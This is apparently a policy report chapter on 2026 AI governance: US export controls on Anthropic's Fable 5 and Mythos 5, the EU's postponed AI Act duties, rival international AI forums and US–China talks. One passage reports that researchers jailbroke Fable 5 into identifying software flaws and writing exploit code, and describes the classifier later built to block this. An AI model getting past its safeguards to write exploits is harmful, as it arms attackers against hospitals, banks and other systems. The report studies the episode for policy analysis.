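Agencies can use a month of early access to repair their systems before attackers get a comparable model. The government can also use it to gain an advantage over other countries. Trump's stated aims in the order include "global AI dominance", and an intelligence agency that sees a powerful hacking tool first could report the flaws it finds or keep some of them for spying. Foreign governments could not tell which it had done, so keeping flaws secret would be hidden action in the strict sense, although nothing in the order shows that the NSA intends to do this. The order calls for limits on how the government uses a developer's model but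 leaves officials and companies to work them out.

There are good reasons to classify the test itself, since a published test could show attackers which abilities matter and let companies train a model to score just below the threshold. RUSI contrasts the order with the EU's AI Act, under which the EU's AI Office can demand access to a model for evaluation on published legal grounds. The EU could also keep its evaluation questions secret, but companies would at least know who may ask for access and under what law.

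### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two models on 9 June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on sale to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. He ordered the company not to give either model to any foreign national without a licence, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched both models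 off for everyone, including Americans.

This was the first export control on specific AI models, Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), explains why the legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if nobody transfers the underlying technology. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Lutnick relied partly on a rule meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but he applied it to all foreigners.

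The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor. They had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic later tested eight other models on the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all could write the same code.

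Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the ban protected nobody from this technique, because anyone could have used another model. The government says the danger was wider than one demonstration. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". The administration also says that Anthropic did not take the warning seriously enough at first.

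An official who believes that hackers may soon have a tool like Mythos could sensibly act before investigating. But nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British security agency lost it. The rule makes more sense as a defence against foreign spies, but for that purpose it needed to cover only some countries. Kessler said that letters of this kind do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. A review by those departments might have led somebody to ask whether the rule should apply to allies.

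The evidence for advantage is weak at this stage, because the government had little to gain from a shutdown that also hit American companies. The evidence for concealment is mixed. Just Security, a legal journal, noted soon afterwards that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The details of a jailbreak are worth keeping secret, but publishing the legal basis for a ban would not endanger anyone, and by withholding it the department made the ban harder to challenge.

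### How the controls ended

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said the organisations were American and that they operate and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

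*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so customers bear part of the burden of the settlement. Anthropic added that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. It is hard to see why the models had to stay off for more than two weeks if the researchers thought this of the old safeguards.

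Besides a repair, Anthropic promised the government three things for models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security: expanded early access, staff to work with government testers, and a significant amount of computing power reserved for government testing and research. Some of this continued earlier work. But the government had worried in the spring about its share of Anthropic's computing power, and after the dispute it had a promise of more. This is better evidence of advantage than the ban itself, although a government that wanted only to test models carefully would have asked for much the same. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

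The episode also made cooperation under the June order less voluntary. When a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate, he answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that declines to give the government 30 days of access to a model therefore risks receiving a letter that cuts off its foreign customers.

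Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's powers.

### Did Washington tell the European Commission to ask permission?

In late May, before the directive, Commission officials prepared to visit Anthropic in San Francisco. The Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, a Bloomberg story, quotes one unnamed person who thought that any EU access would "likely require approval" from the US government. The claim that the Commission had to ask Washington comes from this prediction, which does not show that any official told the Commission to do so. In its public statement on 1 June, the Commission mentioned only "productive meetings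 with Anthropic" and welcomed possible future access.

After 12 June, American permission really was necessary, so asking Anthropic alone for access would have been pointless. Although Anthropic was responsible for applying for a licence, the Commission negotiated directly with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

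How much access the EU lost is also uncertain. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA was about to join Project Glasswing. The Next Web says both that ENISA was still in talks when the ban came and that the ban cut off its access. On 1 July, the Commission was still looking forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic about Mythos, so even if ENISA had the model, the wider EU institutions probably did not.

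### How allies responded

Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said after the directive that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Euronews, 2026). The Commission presented the ban as another reason for Europe to develop its own technology. French politicians called for more support for Mistral, the French company that makes Europe's leading AI models.

OpenAI had given the European Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, while the Commission was still asking Anthropic for Mythos. Competition between American companies can therefore limit the harm when one of them withholds a model, but it gives much less protection against the US government, which can tell all of them to withhold their models.

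Britain had been better placed than the rest of Europe. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, helped it look for ways past Fable 5's safeguards before the model went on sale. Anthropic's account concerns only this testing, not the use of the model to protect British hospitals. The work did not win Britain an exemption from the ban. The Next Web reported that the prime minister's office asked the White House for one and was told there was "zero chance". The ban also covered AISI's foreign staff, so it shut out a team that might have helped to judge how serious the jailbreak was.

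The United Arab Emirates asked to help set the rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should be included so that countries apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

### Who bears the loss when foreign defenders go without

A bank can use a model like Mythos to find holes in its own systems before a criminal does. If the US government bars a foreign bank from using it, the bank and its customers suffer most of the loss from any attack that follows. If the government allows it and an attacker gets hold of the model, some of the damage will fall on Americans, who will blame the officials who allowed it.

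Suppose that giving Mythos to a group of foreign hospitals and banks would prevent $1 billion in expected losses, $100 million of which Americans would bear. If an attacker gained access to the model through one of them, the damage would be $50 billion, including $20 billion in the United States. A government that counted everyone's losses equally would share the model if doing so added less than 2 percentage points to the chance of such an attack, while one that counted only American losses would refuse at anything above 0.5 points. If the true increase is 1 point, refusing has a net expected cost to the world of $500 million, but if it is 3 points, refusing is right even when everyone's losses count equally.

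This externality becomes moral hazard because foreigners cannot see how the government makes its decision. The threshold for a covered model is classified and Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, so a British hospital can't tell whether a refusal was based on a careful estimate of 3 points, based on a guess, or meant to protect the NSA's share of computing power. Officials have less reason to estimate carefully if nobody who suffers from a mistake can check their work.

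Anthropic's incentives were similar in April. An attack carried out with Mythos would have damaged the company's reputation, while few people would have blamed it for an attack on a hospital that didn't have the model. But Anthropic also earned money from each customer it admitted, which may be one reason it wanted to expand access faster than the White House did.

Foreign defenders benefit from the model even when they can't use it. Much of the world runs the same operating systems and browsers, so when an American company repairs one, a hospital in Lisbon gets the update too. The June order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs. But an update doesn't fix software the hospital wrote itself or a system its staff set up badly. The hospital needs its own access to the model to find those faults.

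Making models available also carries risks. In late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets, according to an account by Anthropic that RUSI cites. The group did not need a model as strong as Mythos. RUSI also argues that attention to the most advanced models can distract from basic precautions, such as proper login controls and resistance to phishing (fake messages that trick people into revealing passwords). A hospital without these precautions might gain more from adopting them than from using any model.

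### The limits on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

The government used a softer method with OpenAI. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it did this at the government's request and called the limit a short-term step towards a "repeatable process for future model releases". It also complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable.

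OpenAI needed no licence, and its restriction did not depend on anyone's nationality. But it agreed to the government's request two weeks after Anthropic had lost every user of its two newest models, so its consent is weak evidence of what it would have chosen freely. The government appears to have acted out of caution, since the request delayed access for American customers as well as foreign ones.

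In September, OpenAI limited access to only the advanced hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, much as Anthropic had divided Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Restricting dangerous functions addresses the danger better than banning foreigners, because it keeps those functions from American criminals and lets foreign hospitals use the model for everything else. But a foreign hospital still can't use the model to test its defences thoroughly, which is the use that matters here, unless somebody accepts it as a tester. OpenAI has a commercial reason to choose large customers as testers, and the government has a political reason to prefer Americans.

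### Sacks's objection

In the spring, David Sacks was one of the officials who doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to expand. By late June he had left the administration's top AI post and was criticising the limits on Anthropic and OpenAI. He recalled that Trump had promised to win the AI race by being "pro-innovation" and wrote, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that investors were worried too. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the limits "hugely bearish", because AI companies are worth less if the government can delay their best products.

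Chinese companies face no such limits from Washington. Axios cites two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. This partly supports Sacks's argument, since withholding an American model achieves little if an attacker can use an equally good Chinese one. But it also means the United States had lost its lead in this field before the limits began.

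The direct cost of the 18-day ban was probably small, judging by Anthropic's successful share sale in November. Sacks has a stronger case about foreign customers, who learned in June that they could lose an American model overnight. RUSI expects more of them to turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the most popular are Chinese, and Singapore's national AI programme already builds on one of them, Alibaba's Qwen.

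If RUSI is right, the limits could also make hacking harder to prevent. Anthropic keeps the data of Fable 5's users for 30 days to look for jailbreaks, and can cut off an account. A developer can't do either with a model that runs on someone else's computers. A government that withholds a monitored model may therefore push some users towards an unmonitored one, though most hospitals and banks that switched would pose no danger.

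### Access rules since July

The White House finished its framework for early access at the beginning of August and decided not to publish it. Officials went through it with selected companies at meetings on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners, and that the EU declined to comment. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

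Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say that the document will keep changing as the technology does. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test. But he told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Allies have a particular reason to agree with him, because they can't prepare for or argue against a rule that might exclude them if they haven't seen it.

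Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing these models is more useful because they are close to what customers will get. With this approach, though, the government may learn little about models a company uses only internally, which outsiders already see least.

The Commerce Department issued a broader rule on remote access in November, but it covers computing power, not AI models. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The department also withdrew a January 2025 rule, never enforced under Trump, that would have controlled exports of model weights, the numbers that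 make up a trained model. The June letters are still the only guidance companies have on access to the models themselves.

The chip rule shows that the department can write a narrower control. It names the countries the department is worried about and requires suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. A similar rule for Mythos would have needed identity checks that Anthropic lacked in June, but it would have left British and French hospitals free to use the model.

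## The delay of EU duties and the division of international AI forums

The US government withheld information from its allies by keeping its early-access rules secret. Competition can divide the governance of AI in two other ways. A government can weaken or delay its own rules to match lighter ones abroad, or it can set up a rival institution with friendly governments. An apparent example of each came in July 2026, when the EU postponed many of the duties it places on AI companies and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found an AI organisation led by China.

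### How competition can divide governance

Suppose a safety rule would cost a country's companies €3 billion a year and prevent €5 billion in harm to its own people. If a rival country adopts the same rule, both are €2 billion better off. But if the rival has no such rule, and business worth another €4 billion moves there, the stricter country ends up €2 billion worse off, which puts the two governments in a prisoner's dilemma.

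All the harm in this example is domestic, so neither government shifts risk onto the other. Moral hazard arises if some of the harm would fall abroad and a government can relax enforcement unnoticed, for instance by keeping a strict law but hiring too few inspectors.

Rival institutions and secrecy leave each group of governments with only part of the evidence. Suppose two groups test the same model, and each has an independent 50% chance of finding a dangerous fault. If they share their results, each group's chance of learning about the fault rises to 75%.

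Sharing test results also encourages free riding. Suppose knowing about the fault is worth €30 million to each group, and a €10 million test has a 50% chance of finding it. A group working alone would run the test, because it is worth €15 million to that group. If the group can count on the other's results, its own test raises its chance of knowing only from 50% to 75%. This is worth €7.5 million, less than the test costs, so the group stops testing, even though its test would be worth €15 million to the two groups together. Governments that agree to share results therefore also have to agree on who pays for the tests.

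### What the EU postponed

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Many of its duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps control a medical device. Companies that sell these systems must check their data, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's dates.

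| Duty | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems sold on their own | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
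| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

General-purpose models can do many kinds of task and include the frontier models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out that the Omnibus did not suspend their developers' duties. Only the European Commission can enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue.

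The Commission can therefore act as the outside party that collects penalties from shirking members in Holmstrom's model of teams. It also has power over American companies that sell in Europe. Its powers are probably weakest over models that a company uses only internally or never offers to Europeans, so a developer could avoid some scrutiny by withholding a model, though it would lose a large market.

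Enforcement also requires staff. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the new law, estimated that its additional supervisory work would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could come from other posts. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that regulators generally can't match the technical staff or computing power of the companies they oversee, and so depend on what developers tell them. Foreign governments would notice a change in the Act's dates much sooner than they would notice a shortage of skilled inspectors in Brussels.

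### How legislators changed the proposal

The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. The EU's data protection authorities accepted that some delay might be justified but warned against making core protections depend too heavily on the standards, according to the law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

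Parliament and the member states turned the proposal's latest possible start dates into fixed dates. This gave companies certainty, but the public may have to wait longer for the duties to apply. Under the original proposal, the duties for hiring software would have begun in June 2027 if the Commission had confirmed in December 2026 that everything was ready.

Legislators also made several parts of the proposal stricter. The Commission wanted to remove companies' duty to teach their staff about AI, but the final law keeps a milder version. The Commission also wanted to stop requiring companies to register certain systems that they judge exempt from the high-risk rules, but legislators only simplified the registration. They shortened the proposed grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to four and banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material. A legislature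 trying only to match lighter rules abroad would have had little reason to make these changes.

The new dates may nevertheless encourage some companies to hurry. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the duties for it begin, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A company with a nearly finished product in November 2027 would save money by releasing it that month instead of in January. It would also have a reason to delay a major redesign, even one that made the product safer.

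### Why the EU delayed

Legislators mainly cited practical problems, and these were real. The standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, many national authorities were not ready, and starting on time could have raised costs significantly. The law firm MoFo's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the committee writing the standards indicated the full set might not be available before December 2026, four months after the duties were due to start. Without the standards, a company could spend heavily on compliance and still not know whether it would satisfy a regulator.

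Industry groups had pressed for a delay for the same reason. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE complained of missing standards and of "artificial time pressure" in the debate. Its members stood to save money, so its support is weak evidence that the delay was necessary. The data protection authorities' partial agreement is stronger evidence because they had no such interest.

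Fear of falling behind other countries also contributed to the delay. The European Commission opened its proposal by stating the aim of strengthening European competitiveness and mentioned the missing standards only later. It expected the package to save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million, which is less than €1 per EU resident. Savings of that size would do little to help Europe catch up with the United States or China, though the Commission also expected benefits it could not quantify. It did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, and in its explanatory memorandum it did not quantify the harm that the postponed rules might have prevented.

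The clearest evidence of this fear comes from an earlier dispute, which *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. They wanted companies to regulate themselves so that Europeans could compete in "the global race of AI". France had proposed regulating these models only 18 months earlier. In between, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, the former minister Cédric O, had warned that high compliance costs could kill it. France's reversal looks like fear of a race, but it could also have been an attempt to protect a favoured company.

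According to Kraus, the Trump administration lobbied against putting the AI Act into effect, and in February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan tariffs and other measures against foreign rules that discriminate against American companies. Chatham House lists fear of an American backlash, industry pressure and the wish for growth among the reasons for the EU's retreat.

The EU delayed the duties that depended on unfinished standards and left the rules on general-purpose models in place. A government worried about the frontier race, or anxious to please Washington, would have loosened those rules first, because they apply directly to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Missing standards therefore explain the main delay best. They explain the rest of the package less well, since relief for medium-sized companies and a milder training duty would have saved money even if every standard had been ready.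 American pressure could still affect how strictly the Commission uses its new powers.

The EU's delay is weak evidence of moral hazard between states. Europeans will bear most of the loss if hiring software unfairly rejects applicants in Spain or a medical device harms patients in Poland, and the new dates are public. The delay has mainly shifted risk within the EU, from companies to the people affected by their products.

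### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The first international summit on AI safety took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. One was Zhipu AI of China, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement.

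The Paris summit of February 2025 turned to economic opportunity. China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that regulation could paralyse a promising technology. The British government said the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal enough with national security.

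In February 2026, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which was general and relied on voluntary measures. Because the summits can't require anything from governments, a country has little to gain by refusing to sign a declaration that commits it to little.

Changes in what governments agreed to put in writing are more informative. In 2023, the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large advanced economies, produced a voluntary code under which developers would test for dangers such as biological threats. Kraus notes that the G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity does not contain the word "safety". The G7 still mentioned the strain AI puts on power grids, but it left out biological threats and fraud with fake recordings.

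### The network of testing institutes

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced models. In late 2024, the US government announced a network linking them with counterparts in allied countries such as Japan, Canada and South Korea, as well as the EU. China is not a member. The network can organise joint tests and compare methods, but it cannot require companies to hand over models or members to share their results.

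The institutes have since moved away from the word "safety". In 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and stopped working on bias and freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December 2025, the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

One of CAISI's new duties is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Suppose CAISI found a fault in an American model that the Commission could use to justify a fine. Sharing the finding would help protect Europeans, but it might also lead to the kind of regulation CAISI is supposed to resist. If CAISI kept quiet, the Commission would have no easy way to find out, so this would be hidden action between governments that still call each other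 partners. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

Technical cooperation continued despite the name changes. Kraus reports that several institutes still tested models together in 2025 and that Britain and Canada signed an agreement on joint work. However, much of this work depends on developers' permission and on governments that can withdraw their allies' access at short notice, as the United States did with its ban in June 2026.

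### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise evidence about AI for all UN members. The Dialogue gives governments and others a place to discuss policy, and the General Assembly planned the Dialogue's first full meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can inspect a model or order a developer to stop.

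The US government objected to the panel anyway. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. American diplomats argued that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role.

Chatham House also finds that the UN lacks technical capacity, faces spending cuts and usually seeks consensus, which can leave only the proposals that the least willing government will accept. The need for consensus matters less for a scientific panel than for a treaty, because experts can report that a danger is likely even if some governments would prefer not to act on it. No other forum offers the same evidence to nearly every country. But the panel's experts will still depend on companies and governments for much of what they know about unreleased models.

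### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. At the time, a Chinese official said that the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

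On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will be based. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam among the countries that signed two weeks later.

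La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that the agreement had 38 signatories by November and that China had become the first to ratify it. WAICO held its first summit in Beijing that month. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement took effect on 26 November, but Russia's decree accepting it took effect the same day, so the date may apply only to Russia.

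No G7 or EU country had joined the new organisation when The Business Times' *Waico*, an opinion article from Singapore, discussed it in the autumn. China invited the EU, according to Zerkalo.az, an Azerbaijani site citing the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. In November, China's ambassador in Washington also asked the United States to join, UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports. China gave up little by inviting governments that would probably decline, but accepting would have given Western governments a chance to influence the guidelines.

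WAICO attracts poorer countries mostly by offering access to technology. Klerk.ru lists its tasks as sharing experience and technology, aligning national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. None of these tasks involves inspecting developers or limiting what members may build. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official at the Beijing summit asked for affordable access to models and computing power and complained about technological restrictions. Iran also proposed a department for AI ethics, so some members may want WAICO to do more than distribute technology.

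The United States launched Pax Silica in late 2025 to secure supplies of chips and other things needed for AI, and the European Commission has joined on behalf of the EU. Chatham House describes it as a coalition based on capabilities and economic advantage rather than shared democratic values. Pax Silica and WAICO compete for influence, but a country could belong to both without breaking a safety rule in either, since neither is mainly about how carefully companies test their models.

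| Forum | Who takes part | Who refused or stayed out | What it can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Dozens of governments, with companies and researchers | The United States and Britain did not sign in Paris. | Nothing binding |
| Institute network | The United States, Britain, the EU and other allies | China is not a member. | Nothing, but it can organise joint tests |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Experts on the panel, and all UN members in the Dialogue | The United States voted against the panel's membership. | Nothing, but the panel reports evidence |
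| WAICO | 38 signatories, including China and Russia | No G7 or EU country had joined. | No known powers over developers |
| Pax Silica | The United States and partners, including the EU | China is outside the group. | Cooperation on supply chains, not model testing |

### Whether racing caused the division

Chatham House argues that competition between the United States and China, each hoping for a lead the other could not match, has stalled talks on global AI governance. It says that the American government has no reason to let an international agreement constrain companies it could regulate itself, and that the Chinese government would not give outsiders access to confidential model weights. This is a strong explanation for why no treaty limits AI development.

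The desire to win the race explains the refusals to support the Paris statement and the UN panel less well. Neither could have slowed an American company directly, so a government interested only in winning had little to gain by rejecting them. Such a government might still fear that weak texts would lead to stronger ones later, but that fear should apply to China too, and China supported both.

Older disputes explain the American refusals better than competition with China does. In his first term, before the release of ChatGPT, Trump withdrew or moved to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement, the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council. Kraus shows that his administration's quarrel with European technology law also covers data protection and online platforms. Some Republicans also believe that "AI safety" often means left-wing policy on race, gender and misinformation,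 and an official who believes this may reject a text on AI ethics for reasons unrelated to China.

A comparison with the Biden administration supports this explanation. Biden also competed with China and tightened controls on chip exports, but this did not prevent cooperation in 2024. That year, his administration introduced the General Assembly's first major resolution on AI, which China supported, and he and President Xi Jinping agreed to limit AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons. Much of that cooperation faded after the change of president.

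The comparison is imperfect because the race also changed in the month Trump took office. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which one influential Trump donor called "AI's Sputnik moment". In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states that learn they are close to a rival can become less careful. A Democratic president might therefore also have become less cooperative in 2025, though probably not in the same forums or for the same reasons.

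The race more clearly affected what like-minded governments wrote. In a 2025 summary of its plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months, NATO wrote that it needed to win a "technology adoption race" and should accept some procedural risks to do so. The allies agreed to be less cautious rather than splitting over the issue.

WAICO is harder to classify because trade conflict and racing overlap. Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai the day after the signing and warned against stretching the concept of national security, which The Business Times took as a reply to American policy. The United States restricts chip exports partly to stay ahead in AI, so a Chinese institution that responds to those restrictions is indirectly a product of the race. But China has also long been interested in leading poorer countries and in international bodies where Western governments have less influence.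 Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents WAICO as China's answer to the needs of the Global South. China wants to promote this account, but it fits the list of members.

### When several forums are useful

A single world forum for AI would have serious disadvantages. If each country had an independent 99% chance of accepting a proposal, ten countries would all accept it about 90% of the time, but all 193 UN members would only about 14% of the time. Negotiators would probably weaken a proposal until nobody objected. A smaller group can agree on a stricter standard, try it out and let others copy it.

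Forums can also serve different purposes. The UN panel can give nearly every country the same account of the evidence, the institutes can test models under confidentiality, and the EU can fine a company that breaks the law. WAICO could help countries that have little AI expertise. If a political dispute blocked one of these, the others could continue their work. Kraus adds that waiting before adopting international rules can let governments design them for AI systems that work differently from today's.

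These advantages are smaller when governments use a new forum to avoid an older one. A country could cite its membership of WAICO as evidence of responsible AI policy while refusing to share its test results with anyone. Companies could likewise offer their models first in places with lighter rules. Small groups also have trouble with dangers that cross borders, since an accident in a country that never joined can still harm careful members.

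The existing forums are partly connected. WAICO's founders committed it to the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, but insisted that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The United States and China also agreed to hold direct talks on AI in September 2026, after the summer's incidents. Their agreement partly supports Chatham House's prediction that serious cooperation may have to wait for a crisis.

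Companies may adopt similar practices even where governments' rules differ. Chatham House reports that most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which explains how to meet the AI Act's duties on transparency, safety and security. A developer that follows the code for its European customers may find it cheaper to test and document one model for all its customers, and people outside the EU would then benefit from rules their own governments never adopted. They would lose that benefit if the developer made a separate European version or stopped selling its best models in the EU.

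## The US–China dialogue and proposals for a verified pause

The US government has been wary of international bodies that might govern AI, but in September 2026 it agreed to discuss the technology directly with China. So far the two governments have also agreed to warn each other of accidents and to keep people involved in military decisions. Some researchers have modelled a more ambitious agreement, a pause in development that each country could verify.

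### What the two governments agreed

After President Xi visited Washington in late September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The name comes from Trump's preferred term for AI. The next exchange was due by November. The two governments also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

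Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the channel in talks before the summit. On 10 November he said he also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that their countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cites China's state news agency. The next day, Bessent described a more specific understanding that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent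 says*. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding.

Trump added on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

| Understanding | Who announced it, and how | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
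| Regular dialogue | The White House, in its September fact sheet | What the talks should produce |
| Incident channel | The White House, in the same fact sheet | What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel and what follows an alert |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, in a television interview | Which operations are "major" and what involvement means |
| Joint guardrails | Trump, at a press conference | What they would require, and when |

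Neither government has announced a limit on how capable AI systems may become or how much computing power a developer may use. Nor has either offered to let the other inspect its data centres or training records.

The understanding on military decisions would be hard to check even if the two governments wrote it down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is technically involved in the decision, but a rival government can't see how carefully the officer considered each one.

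### Where each government stands on slowing down

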